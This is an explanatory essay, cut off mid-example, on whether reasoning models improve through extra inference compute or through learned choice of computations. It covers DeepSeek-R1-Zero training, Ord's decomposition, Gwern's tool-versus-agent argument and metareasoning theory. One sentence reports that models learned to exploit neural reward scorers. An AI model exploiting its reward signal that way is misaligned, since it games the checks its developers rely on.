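# Why Reasoning Models Do Better: More Inference Compute or Learned Control over Computation

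## What reasoning models do and the two explanations of their gains

A reasoning model is a language model that has learned to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Developers make one by further training an existing language model, called the base model, mostly by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. OpenAI launched the first, o1, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1, which it released openly along with a long account of the training.

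Reasoning models beat their base models by wide margins on competition mathematics and programming. They also use much more inference compute, which is the computation a trained model does to answer a question. There are two competing explanations for the gains. The compute explanation is that reasoning models do better mainly because they compute more per question, which simpler methods can also do. The agency explanation is that training teaches the model how to choose its next computation, and that this choice improves results beyond what the amount of compute accounts for.

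### Tokens and compute

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program draws one token, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a decision process. The state is the question plus everything the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and the process stops at an end-of-text token or when it reaches the token limit. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, so every language model is a policy, both before and after reasoning training.

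Each run of the network passes through the same layers, whether the next token is a comma or the crucial step of a proof. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model of R1, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion take part in computing any one token. A common rule of thumb counts two arithmetic operations per active parameter. If $N$ is the number of active parameters and $T$ the number of tokens in the trace (the chain of thought that the model writes for one question), the cost is about

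$$C \approx 2NT,$$

or some 74 billion operations per token for this model. The figure is rough because each new token also draws on all the earlier ones, and that part of the cost grows with the text. But the network cannot work longer on one token than on another, so the model can spend more on a hard question only by writing more tokens. In DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company reports that R1 wrote 8,793 thinking tokens per problem on average over 366 competition problems from 2024. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without reasoning training, wrote 711.

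### The training loop

The reinforcement learning repeats four steps. The numbers here are those of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of R1.

1. The model writes 16 separate traces for each question, each ending in an answer. One training step takes 32 questions, hence 512 traces.
2. A program checks the answers. In mathematics it compares the final answer with a reference answer; in programming it runs the code on test cases.
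3. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The model earns a further reward for keeping its reasoning and its answer inside the required tags.
4. An algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) adjusts the network's weights, so that the tokens of better-than-average traces become more probable and the tokens of the others less.

"Better than average" has an exact meaning in step 4. If $r_i$ is the reward of trace $i$, its advantage is

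$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}.$$

If 4 of the 16 traces are right, and we ignore the reward for tags, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right trace then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

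Every token in a trace shares the same advantage. If the model makes an error in a trace and then corrects it, the error gets as much credit as the correction. Useful steps get more credit overall only across many traces, because they appear more often in the ones that reach the right answer. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the peer-reviewed account of the same work, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) stress that the accuracy reward depends only on the final answer and doesn't constrain the reasoning, so the model isn't told which steps to write. They also chose not to have a second neural network score the reasoning, because they had seen models learn to exploit such networks.

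The method needs answers that a program can check, which is why DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training data. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* contrasts this with ordinary chatbot training, where the reward depends on readers' subjective preferences. The base model must also sometimes reach a right answer, because otherwise, as Liu and colleagues point out, there is no reward to learn from.

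### What happened to DeepSeek-R1-Zero

R1-Zero is a clean case because DeepSeek applied the loop directly to the base model, without first training it on worked examples of reasoning. The run lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million traces. DeepSeek tracked accuracy during the run on the 2024 problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. In the 2025 results, the average accuracy of a single trace rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and majority voting over several traces raised accuracy further, to 86.7%.

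The traces grew longer throughout the run. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped. Reflective words such as "wait", "verify" and "mistake" together became five to seven times as frequent as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. The spike came so close to the change in maximum length that it is hard to tell whether the new limit caused it.

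Most of the improvement came on hard problems. On MATH, a set of competition problems with five difficulty levels, accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%, while accuracy on the three easier levels reached 90 to 95% early and stayed there.

### Ways to spend a budget

Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, samples several answers to the same question independently and returns the most common one. It needs no checker, but it fails when a wrong answer appears more often than the right one.

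Best-of-n selection also draws n answers, but a separate scorer, such as a reward model or a set of test cases, rates each one and the system returns the top one. Even if some of the n answers are right, the system returns one of them only if the scorer rates it highest.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k independent samples is correct, as judged by a perfect checker. For a question that the model gets right with probability $p$ per sample, it equals $1-(1-p)^k$. At $p = 0.05$ and $k = 64$ this is 96%, although a majority vote would probably be wrong. Pass@k therefore measures whether any of the samples is correct, but a user without a checker cannot reliably pick out the correct one. For the finished R1 on AIME 2024, *DeepSeek-R1* gives 79.8% for a single sample, 86.7% for a majority vote over 64 samples and 90.0% for pass@64. The benchmark has thirty problems, so the last two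 figures differ by one problem.

All three of these use compute in parallel, so no sample can build on what another has found. A single long trace uses compute in series, because each token depends on the ones before it and later steps can build on earlier results. Sixty-four traces of 500 tokens take about as much compute as one trace of 32,000 tokens, but the long trace has much greater serial depth, which is the number of steps that must happen one after another. Greater depth doesn't ensure that the model chooses its steps well, since it could fill 32,000 tokens by repeating the same failed idea.

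### The two explanations

Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) presents a version of the compute explanation. Ord divides the gain from base model to reasoning model into two parts. Reinforcement learning brings a notable boost even when the number of tokens is held fixed. It also lets the model productively use traces about 30 times as long, and in Ord's example these longer traces account for much more of the gain. He concludes that inference scaling improves results by giving the model more time, not by making it more intelligent.

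Supporters of the agency explanation would emphasize the words "productive use". At each point in a trace, a model could carry on, check a result, try another approach or stop and answer. Training raises the probability of continuations that tend to lead to right answers. The general idea is older than reasoning models. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that a system that can choose how to compute, and on what, will outperform one that cannot.

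Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, put the idea in mathematical form. They add "thought actions" to the standard model of reinforcement learning. A thought action earns no reward and changes nothing in the outside world; it only moves the agent from one thought state $\tau$ to another, $\tau'$, in which its policy may behave differently. In a language model the trace so far plays the part of the thought state. Write $v(s,\tau)$ for the reward that the agent can expect in situation $s$ with thought state $\tau$, later rewards counting for less. Hanna and Corrado prove that if a step of exact policy improvement replaces an ordinary action with a thought action, then

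$$v(s,\tau') > v(s,\tau).$$

The agent learns to think when thinking leads to a state from which its existing policy does better. In their example, an agent has to reach the goal at one end of a ten-square corridor. At first, it walks away from the goal in one thought state and towards it in the other. After one round of improvement, it has learned to switch thought state before walking. After ten rounds, it walks straight to the goal without thinking, because thinking would now only delay it. So thinking helps an imperfect policy that already contains better behaviour than it shows by default. The theorem makes the agency explanation coherent, but the size of the effect in a real reasoning model has to be measured.

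### Why the training curves cannot decide

R1-Zero became more accurate during training as its reasoning traces grew longer, which both explanations predict. Training changed the model's weights and the length of its traces together, so we can't tell from the curves how much of the gain came from using more compute and how much from using it better.

Traces can also get longer for reasons that have little to do with reasoning. Liu and colleagues found one in the GRPO formula as originally published, which divides each trace's contribution by its length. A wrong trace with the advantage of −0.58 from the example above receives a penalty of 0.00058 per token if it is 1,000 tokens long, but only a tenth of that if it is 10,000 tokens long. Because longer wrong answers are penalized less per token, the model drifts towards producing them. When Liu and colleagues removed this division, together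 with the division by the standard deviation, wrong answers stopped getting longer and accuracy held up. An experiment in *RL in Name Only?* (2025) is consistent with this: training on both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than training on right answers alone.

It is uncertain how much of R1-Zero's own growth this explains. The objective DeepSeek published does not divide by length. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that the bias is fairly minor in GRPO, because right and wrong samples roughly balance, but more serious in a related algorithm.

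The reflective vocabulary is weak evidence too. Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 MATH questions and found that it wrote phrases like "Wait, I'm overthinking" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero did so more often, but its more reflective answers were not reliably more accurate.

Longer responses are not always more accurate. When DeepSeek tried the same training on two smaller models, their responses grew longer and more repetitive with no meaningful gain on AIME. After training, a model's longer responses can even be less accurate on average than its shorter ones, because harder problems lead to longer traces. R1 uses under 7,000 thinking tokens on simple competition problems and over 18,000 on the hardest, where it also fails most.

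### A prediction that separates them

A better test is to give a model without reasoning training as much inference compute as the reasoning model, along with a sensible fixed procedure for using it, such as majority voting. That model should then perform nearly as well as the reasoning model if the compute explanation is right, whereas a clear gap should remain if the agency explanation is right.

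Let $A_0$ be the accuracy of the base model and $A_R$ that of the reasoning model, and let $b$ be a small budget and $B$ a large one. Then the whole gain splits as

$$A_R(B) - A_0(b) = \big[A_0(B) - A_0(b)\big] + \big[A_R(B) - A_0(B)\big].$$

The first bracket is the gain from more compute without reasoning training, and the second is the gain from the training at equal compute. For R1-Zero, the left side is 77.9 − 15.6, or 62.3 points, but the training curves don't include $A_0(B)$, the base model's score at the large budget. DeepSeek tried majority voting on GPT-4o and found little benefit, but GPT-4o is not R1's base model.

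Ord splits the same gain along the other route, through $A_R(b)$, the reasoning model on a short budget. His larger share is then $A_R(B) - A_R(b)$, in which the trained model does all the extra computing. Those who credit inference compute can claim that share because the budget grew, and those who credit learned control can claim it because a trained policy used the budget. His division and the one above would agree only if extra compute helped the base model as much as it helped the reasoning model, which is the point in dispute.

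Even a large second bracket would leave some doubt about whether learned control produced the gap. If the base model uses its compute budget to vote over many sampled answers and the reasoning model uses its budget on one long trace, the two also differ in serial depth, which could produce the gap instead.

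## The case that extra inference compute explains the gains

If reasoning models do better mainly because they use more compute, a reasoning model should be only slightly better than its base model when it writes no more than the base model does. The gap should widen as the reasoning model writes more. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford found this pattern in one of the first reasoning models.

### Ord's decomposition

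The comparison requires a reasoning model and its base model, but outsiders often have to guess which base model a company used. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, and assumed that its base model was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The data came from Anson Ho and Arden Berg, who had used the same two models in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), published by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI.

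Users can choose how many tokens Claude 3.7 Sonnet may spend on thinking, so one set of weights yields several scores on the same benchmark, each with its own average number of output tokens. Ord plotted accuracy against the logarithm of the number of tokens $T$ and found nearly a straight line:

$$A_R(T) \approx \alpha + \beta \log_{10} T.$$

Every tenfold increase in tokens adds the same $\beta$ percentage points. The base model supplies a single point, which lies slightly below the line.

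Let $b$ be the number of tokens that the base model wrote, and $B$ the number that the reasoning model wrote at its most generous setting. Ord's split is then

$$A_R(B) - A_0(b) = \big[A_R(b) - A_0(b)\big] + \big[A_R(B) - A_R(b)\big].$$

The first bracket is the vertical distance from the base model's point up to the line, which Ord calls the reinforcement learning (RL) boost. The second is the rise along the line from $b$ to $B$, which he attributes to inference scaling.

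| Benchmark | RL boost (points) | Inference scaling (points) | Share from inference scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

MATH level 5 contains the hardest problems in the MATH set, GPQA Diamond contains PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, and the mock AIME is modeled on the real contest. The improvement took about 30 times as many tokens on MATH and more than 10 times as many on GPQA Diamond.

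The guess about the base model probably did not exaggerate the role of inference compute. If Anthropic also improved the model in other ways, the first bracket includes those improvements, so the true RL boost is smaller than the table shows.

The straight line is a bigger worry, because accuracy can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so the real curve must flatten at both ends. Ord also had to extend the line beyond the data to estimate $A_R(b)$, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes more than its predecessor even with thinking switched off. He accepts that the 92% on the mock AIME comes partly from using a straight line. But with every S-shaped curve he tried, the RL boost stayed substantially smaller than the gain from inference scaling.

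The shares also depend on the size of the larger token budget. On MATH level 5, inference scaling adds 28 points over a thirtyfold increase in tokens, or about 19 points per tenfold increase. If the reasoning model had used only three times as many tokens as the base model, inference scaling would account for 9 points on the same line, and training would still account for 6. Inference scaling's share of the gain would then be 60% instead of 82%.

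### Why Epoch AI found a more even split

Ho and Berg attributed the gains roughly equally to reasoning training and longer thinking. They measured improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more pre-training compute a model without reasoning training would need to match the reasoning model's score. Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text.

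For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped curve relating pre-training compute to score across a family of models. They then found the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score, and divided it by the compute used for the model without reasoning training. The ratio was about 9 for OpenAI's o1 against GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. For the Claude pair, it ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

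Ho and Berg separated the effect of training from the effect of thinking by using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has the same weights whether thinking is on or off. They found that the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking was about the same factor as the further gain from turning thinking on. If the total gain were 10-fold, each step would contribute a factor of about 3.2.

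Much of the disagreement with Ord comes from what "without thinking" means. With thinking switched off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet still reasons step by step in its visible answer, and according to Epoch AI it writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ho and Berg attribute the whole improvement at this setting to training, although they warn that the longer answers make it harder to separate the effects of training and inference scaling. Ord attributes the part that comes with extra tokens to inference scaling.

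At Ord's slope of 19 points per tenfold increase, two to three times as many tokens add roughly 6 to 9 points on MATH level 5. If we credit those points to training instead, it accounts for 12 to 15 of the 34 points, or 34 to 44%, compared with 18% in Ord's table. The different units could account for some of what remains, since an extra percentage point takes more compute near either end of an S-shaped curve than in the middle.

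Ord's accounting is better suited to measuring what training adds at a fixed number of tokens. However, training presumably also made the visible answers longer. If so, the points he attributes to inference scaling come from compute the model uses only because training changed its behaviour.

### The price of more training and of more thinking

Further reinforcement learning also seems to raise scores less than longer thinking does for the same proportional increase in compute. When OpenAI announced o1, it published two graphs of accuracy on AIME, one against reinforcement learning compute and the other against inference compute. Ord compared their slopes in his second essay. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

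If $I$ is inference compute and $R$ is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, then with a training slope of exactly half the inference slope, the middle part of both graphs fits

$$A \approx c + 30\log_{10} I + 15\log_{10} R.$$

A rise of 60 points takes two tenfold increases in $I$ but four in $R$, so Ord estimates that 10,000 times more reinforcement learning achieves what 100 times more inference compute does. By the same formula, ten times more reinforcement learning has about the same effect as using three times as many tokens.

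Ord checked the estimate against later OpenAI models. As training compute increased tenfold four times, from early o1 to the finished o3, accuracy on a version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88%. The last increase was from o1 to o3, which matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens, as the formula predicts. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* also treats the step from o1 to o3 as a tenfold increase in reasoning training. GPT-5 needed about a third of o3's tokens on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs. The GPT-5 check is weak because Ord doesn't know how much reinforcement learning the model received and only notes that another tenfold increase would fit.

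In an online discussion of the essay, Ord combined the slopes into a rough forecast. If developers scale inference by twice as many powers of ten as reinforcement learning, and each power of ten of inference yields twice the gain, inference contributes four times as much as training. Training, with the number of tokens held fixed, would then account for 20% of the gain, close to the 18% he had found for Claude on MATH level 5.

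Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026), a reply to Ord, accepts much of this. It agrees that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible in large part by letting models use longer outputs productively. Hard tasks often need more steps, and the training doesn't seem to fit more steps into a single run of the network, so the model has to write more. It adds that Ord may understate the returns to inference compute, since his figures mostly leave out other ways to use it, such as best-of-n selection.

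Its main objection is to the figure of 10,000, which it would take "with a grain of salt". OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 graphs, and Ord read the slopes from a few points. A preprint of his essay, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, partly answers the complaint about the axes by reproducing a later version of the graphs with relative numbers, which confirm that each graph covers a factor of about 100 in compute. The slopes are still approximate. A rise from 33% to 66% is a little more than half of a rise from 20% to 80%, so taking these figures literally lowers the estimate from 10,000 to about 4,000.

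The slope also depends on the training algorithm. Epoch AI cites a study, done at a much smaller scale than o1, in which an improved method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the algorithm used to train DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the cost of training.

The same reply describes how quickly the inference compute needed for a given score can fall. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult math problems, o4-mini at high reasoning effort needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million for the same score. So the number of tokens doesn't determine the score across models. Better pre-training could account for much of this drop, so the drop isn't clear evidence for learned control either.

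Even knowing exactly how much inference compute can replace a given amount of training compute would not settle the dispute. The inference graph shows o1 after reinforcement learning, not what longer thinking would have done for its base model. The training graph may also include some inference scaling. If o1's traces grew during training as R1-Zero's did, part of the rise from 33% to 66% came from longer traces.

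### One set of weights at several thinking levels

Data from 2026 confirm that the amount of thinking makes a large difference even when the weights stay the same. In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) tested eleven models at several thinking levels on 820 original problems that require combining several kinds of reasoning. They estimated each model's ability in logits (log-odds units), and the leaderboard spans about 3 logits.

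Six of the models gained between 0.62 and 0.92 logits from the lowest thinking level to the high level, and Claude 4.6 Opus gained the most. These gains are comparable to the difference between two frontier models. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored −0.85 with thinking switched off and +0.17 at the medium level, using the same weights.

The returns eventually shrink. GPT 5.4 Pro gained only 0.012 logits from its high to its extra-high level, well within the margin of error. The gains also vary with the task. From medium to high, Patel and colleagues found average gains of 0.26 for logical reasoning and 0.22 for quantitative reasoning, but only 0.12 to 0.13 for spatial problems and world knowledge. This roughly fits the compute explanation, since more steps should help most on problems that take many steps.

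A thinking level is a setting, however, and the compute a model uses can be quite different. On multiple-choice questions, *ReasonLab* (2026) found one large improvement when reasoning was switched on, followed by a long plateau. At the medium setting, the models used an average of 590 to 1,611 reasoning tokens per question, only 7 to 20% of what they were allowed. Raising a limit that the models don't approach is unlikely to change the results, so this plateau isn't good evidence that more thinking wouldn't help.

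In long interactive tasks, more thinking at each step can reduce the total amount of thinking. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, gives results for one model at six levels of reasoning effort in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). It ran each level with two harnesses, which are the programs that connect the model to the game. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other uses OpenAI's context-management features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

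| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Total cost, standard harness | Score with OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% |

Raising effort from low to maximum more than tripled the score on the standard harness, while the total cost fell by about a third. Cost is only a rough guide to compute, but it's hard to attribute this improvement to more total compute. Supporters of the compute explanation could answer that compute per move matters more, and that better moves shorten the game. That doesn't explain the results in the last column, where preserving the model's earlier reasoning nearly eliminated the differences between effort levels and reduced the cost at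 every level, to between $17,000 and $24,000. On these games, the model's access to its earlier reasoning mattered more than how much effort it put into each turn.

A more direct objection comes from *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), which tested gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, on a game with one phase for gathering evidence and another for drawing a conclusion from it. At high reasoning effort, the model wrote about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens per round in the evidence phase and about 2,000 to 5,000 in the conclusion phase. High effort reduced its losses by 3.0 percentage points in the evidence phase and 10.9 in the conclusion phase. The paper argues that this is difficult to reconcile with a pure compute explanation, because the phase with more tokens should have benefited most. But the two phases are different tasks, and the evidence phase may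 have left less room for extra thinking to help. The result rules out an equal benefit per token in both phases, but the compute explanation doesn't require that.

### The missing measurement

All of these experiments compare a reasoning model with itself at different budgets, so they don't measure how much the extra compute would help the base model. A two-by-two table shows why that matters. Its scores are made up for illustration, but the differences between them match Ord's for MATH level 5.

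| | Short budget | Long budget |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50 | not measured |
| Reasoning model | 56 | 84 |

Ord counts the gain from training first, at 6 points, and then the gain from extra compute, at 28 points. Calculating them in the opposite order requires the base model's score on the long budget.

If that score is 78, compute alone adds 28 points, training adds 6 at either budget, and Ord's 82% is the right share by either route. If it is 58, compute alone adds only 8 of the 34 points, or 24%, and training adds 26 at the long budget. Ord's three scores are the same in both cases, so his data can't distinguish them.

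In the second case, the extra compute is worth 28 points to the reasoning model but only 8 to the base model. The difference is an interaction:

$$\big[84 - 56\big] - \big[58 - 50\big] = 20.$$

The 34-point gain then consists of 6 points from training alone, 8 from compute alone, and 20 that appear only when the model has both. Ord's route assigns all 20 to compute, and the other route assigns them all to training. Averaging the two would give compute 18 points and training 16, but that is a convention for sharing credit. Without the training, 26 of the 34 points would disappear.

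Ord's result is still strong evidence that reasoning training did not make Claude 3.7 Sonnet much better when using the same number of tokens, at least on these three benchmarks. According to Ord, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks had claimed that reinforcement learning does make models much better in this way. The result also means that users pay for most of the improvement each time they run the model, which is Ord's main concern.

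Ord writes that the training "teaches the model" to use long chains productively, which implies that the base model couldn't already use them equally well. He doesn't claim in his essays that the base model could have made the same gains by thinking for longer.

One reader asked Ord whether Grok 4, a model from xAI, would do equally well without its reinforcement learning if it had 100 times as much inference compute. Ord didn't predict a score. He replied that most of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from enabling longer chains of thought, so developers can't use it to avoid rising costs per use. Epoch AI goes further and holds that reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks that they couldn't do before with any amount of inference compute. If that is right, Grok 4 without reinforcement learning would score low on those tasks even with the extra compute, but Ord's reply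 doesn't include a measurement of this.

The missing score also depends on the base model's fixed procedure for using its long compute budget. A poor procedure would lower that score and make the training look more valuable than it is.

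## The case that learned control over computation explains the gains

Extra compute improves an answer only if it goes into useful steps. According to the agency explanation, a base model would waste much of the extra compute because it hasn't learned which steps to take. If so, most of the gain that Ord credits to inference scaling would depend on the training.

Researchers had already worked out what a well-chosen computation is worth when Gwern made the general case for systems that choose their own.

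### Gwern's argument

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues against a proposal to make AI safe by building only "tool AIs". Holden Karnofsky, who apparently introduced the term, used Google Maps as his example. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to take it. An agent AI would carry out the best-scoring action itself.

Gwern expects agents to win for two reasons. The first is that people want things done, and a human who has to approve every action slows the system down. The second is that agents will be better at answering questions, because a system that can choose its own computations gets more out of them, even if its only output is an answer.

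In the dispute about reasoning models, agency has a narrower meaning: choosing among computations. A reasoning model that solves a math problem is still a tool by Karnofsky's definition, because a person decides what to do with the solution. But the model chooses what to compute next, and it can do this without having goals in the outside world.

Such choices can occur during training, when an algorithm chooses which data to learn from and how large a step to take. They can also occur within a single computation, when a network chooses which parts of the input to focus on, what to look up in a memory, and how long to keep computing. The last of these, called adaptive computation, lets a network run more iterations on the hard parts of a problem and fewer on the easy parts. Gwern therefore expects such a network to reach a given accuracy faster than one with a fixed number of iterations.

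Adaptive computation needs a penalty for each iteration, because a network that learns only to minimize error will run as long as it can on every problem. R1-Zero's reward included no penalty for length, so a trace could grow up to the maximum without reducing its reward.

Gwern also draws an analogy with experiments. In a conventional clinical trial, researchers fix the number of patients in advance. If they instead run a sequential trial, they check the results as they come in and can often stop after a fraction of that number. With an adaptive design, they can shift samples towards the quantities that are hardest to estimate, which can improve on an equal allocation by 50% or more.

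The theoretical gains are larger in active learning, where the algorithm chooses which examples to have labelled. On a toy problem, the number of labelled examples needed for an error rate of $\varepsilon$ falls from the order of $1/\varepsilon$ to the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. For an error rate of one in a thousand, that is roughly 10 examples instead of 1,000, ignoring constant factors. The algorithm needs fewer labels because it can already predict most of them.

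The essay's most general argument is what Gwern calls a trivial proof. An agent can choose to do nothing except give its answer, which makes it a tool. The policies open to an agent therefore include all those open to a tool. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected performance of policy $\pi$, then

$$\max_{\pi \in \text{agent policies}} J(\pi) \;\geq\; \max_{\pi \in \text{tool policies}} J(\pi).$$

Gwern limits this claim to agents that have enough data to learn not to act where acting doesn't help, and a long enough horizon for the benefits of acting to outweigh the losses from exploration.

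For a language model, the argument implies that a good enough policy for writing traces should do about as well as a fixed procedure. For example, the model could write several attempts in one trace and count the answers, although later attempts might copy earlier ones. But the inequality allows the two sides to be equal, and Gwern acknowledges that someone could accept the proof and still believe that tools and agents are equally intelligent. Evidence for the size of any advantage therefore has to come from elsewhere.

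### What a computation is worth

The analogy with experiments has a gap, because a new patient brings new information from the world, whereas a longer trace only works out what follows from the question and what the network has already learned. The theory of metareasoning, or reasoning about how to reason, closes the gap by treating the result of a computation as evidence. For example, someone who hasn't added up a column of figures is uncertain about the total, and adding them up reduces that uncertainty.

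*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea to 1968, when Matheson and I. J. Good independently proposed choosing computations by how much they were expected to improve the resulting decision. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the theory further in the late 1980s.

Let $V(s)$ be the expected value of the best answer that an agent can give in state $s$, where the state is everything it has worked out so far. A computation moves the agent to a new state $s'$, which it can't predict exactly. If the computation costs $c$, its value is

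$$\text{VOC} = \mathbb{E}[V(s')] - V(s) - c.$$

Yaxin Liu's *Rational Metareasoning* (1999), a summary of a chapter from Russell and Wefald's book on the subject, gives the ideal rule. The agent keeps doing the highest-value computation until all available computations have negative value, then acts.

Suppose a model has two candidate answers, A with a 60% chance of being right and B with 40%, and a right answer is worth 1. It can run a check that points to the right answer 90% of the time. Answering A immediately has an expected value of 0.60. Running the check and following its result has an expected value of 0.90, so the check adds 0.30, minus the value of the computation it uses.

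If the model already assigns A a probability of 95%, the same check can't improve its answer. A result against A would lower that probability only to 68%, and the model should still answer A. Subtracting 0.01 for running the check gives it a net value of −0.01. The check uses the same amount of compute in both cases, but it improves the answer only in the first.

Two checks can be worthwhile even when one is not. If their errors are independent, two results against A lower its probability to 19%, and the model should switch to B. If the model checks once, and again only when the first result goes against A, its expected accuracy rises from 95% to 98.1% with an average of 1.14 checks. With a penalty of 0.01 per check, the net gain is about 0.02.

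A rule that looks only one computation ahead would never begin this plan. Hay and colleagues call this rule the myopic policy and note that it tends to stop too early, because changing a decision often takes more than one computation. They also prove that it never computes in a state where the optimal policy would stop.

To handle longer plans, they treat the choice of computations as a decision process. The state is the list of results so far. Each available computation is an action with cost $c$. Stopping is a further action, which ends the process and earns the value of the best answer. If a policy $\pi$ stops after $n$ computations, its expected value is

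$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[V(s_n) - cn\big].$$

The two explanations emphasize different parts of this formula. On the compute explanation, the model reaches better answers mainly because $n$ is larger, while on the agency explanation it also reaches a better state $s_n$ for a given $n$. A single policy determines both $n$ and $s_n$.

Hay and colleagues also prove that the optimal policy's average number of computations can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by $c$. For the model that is 95% sure of A, perfect information is worth 0.05, so at 0.01 per check it should run at most five checks on average. Individual cases can take far more, because in one of their examples the optimal policy keeps sampling while the evidence is nearly balanced, which can go on for any length of time. Any fixed budget would be too large for some of these cases and too small for others.

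### The theory applied to a trace

In a language model, the chain-of-thought tokens are the computations, the possible answers are the actions, and the length of the trace determines the penalty for computing. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) makes this mapping explicit. *Re-FORC* (2025) uses a simpler version with two actions, in which the model either writes another block of thinking tokens or stops and answers.

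One model can also choose the reasoning steps while another carries them out. *MetaCtrl* (2026) trains a controller to select the next reasoning action for a second model, whose weights stay fixed. In an ordinary reasoning model, the same network both chooses a step, such as "check the second case", and carries it out.

Ordinary reasoning models don't explicitly calculate the value of each computation either. Reinforcement learning may lead the policy to favour valuable computations without estimating their value. De Sabbata and colleagues built the value into the reward instead. Their method, RaM, gives a trace $z$ for question $x$ with correct answer $y$ the reward

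$$\log \pi(y \mid z,x) - \log \pi(y \mid x) - \gamma\, l(z).$$

The first two terms measure how much the trace increases the model's probability of giving the correct answer. The last term subtracts $\gamma$ for each of the trace's $l(z)$ tokens. Raising the probability from 0.2 to 0.8 adds 1.39, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.12. A long trace can therefore raise the total on a hard question and lower it on an easy one.

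De Sabbata and colleagues sampled four traces per question, trained the model on those with above-average reward, and repeated this five times. They compared the result with STaR, an earlier method that trains on any trace leading to the correct answer.

| Model | Method | Rescaled accuracy | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | STaR | 47.4% | 223 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RaM | 50.1% | 171 |
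| Llama-3.1-8B | STaR | 61.9% | 215 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RaM | 63.5% | 146 |

RaM used 23% to 32% fewer tokens with no apparent loss of accuracy, since the differences are within the margins of error. The amount of compute can't explain this, because RaM did at least as well with less. However, the tasks were mostly at school level, and the traces were tiny compared with R1's, which run to thousands of tokens. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) points out that the method makes better use of existing reasoning abilities rather than adding new ones.

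### Finding the first wrong line

A small search problem shows how much computation we can save by using earlier results to choose what to compute next. Suppose a proof has 16 lines, at least one of which is wrong, and we want to find the first wrong line. For any $i$, we can test whether the first $i$ lines are all correct.

If we have to choose all the tests in advance, we need 15 of them, because for each $i$ from 1 to 15, only the test of the first $i$ lines can distinguish a proof that first goes wrong at line $i$ from one that first goes wrong at line $i+1$.

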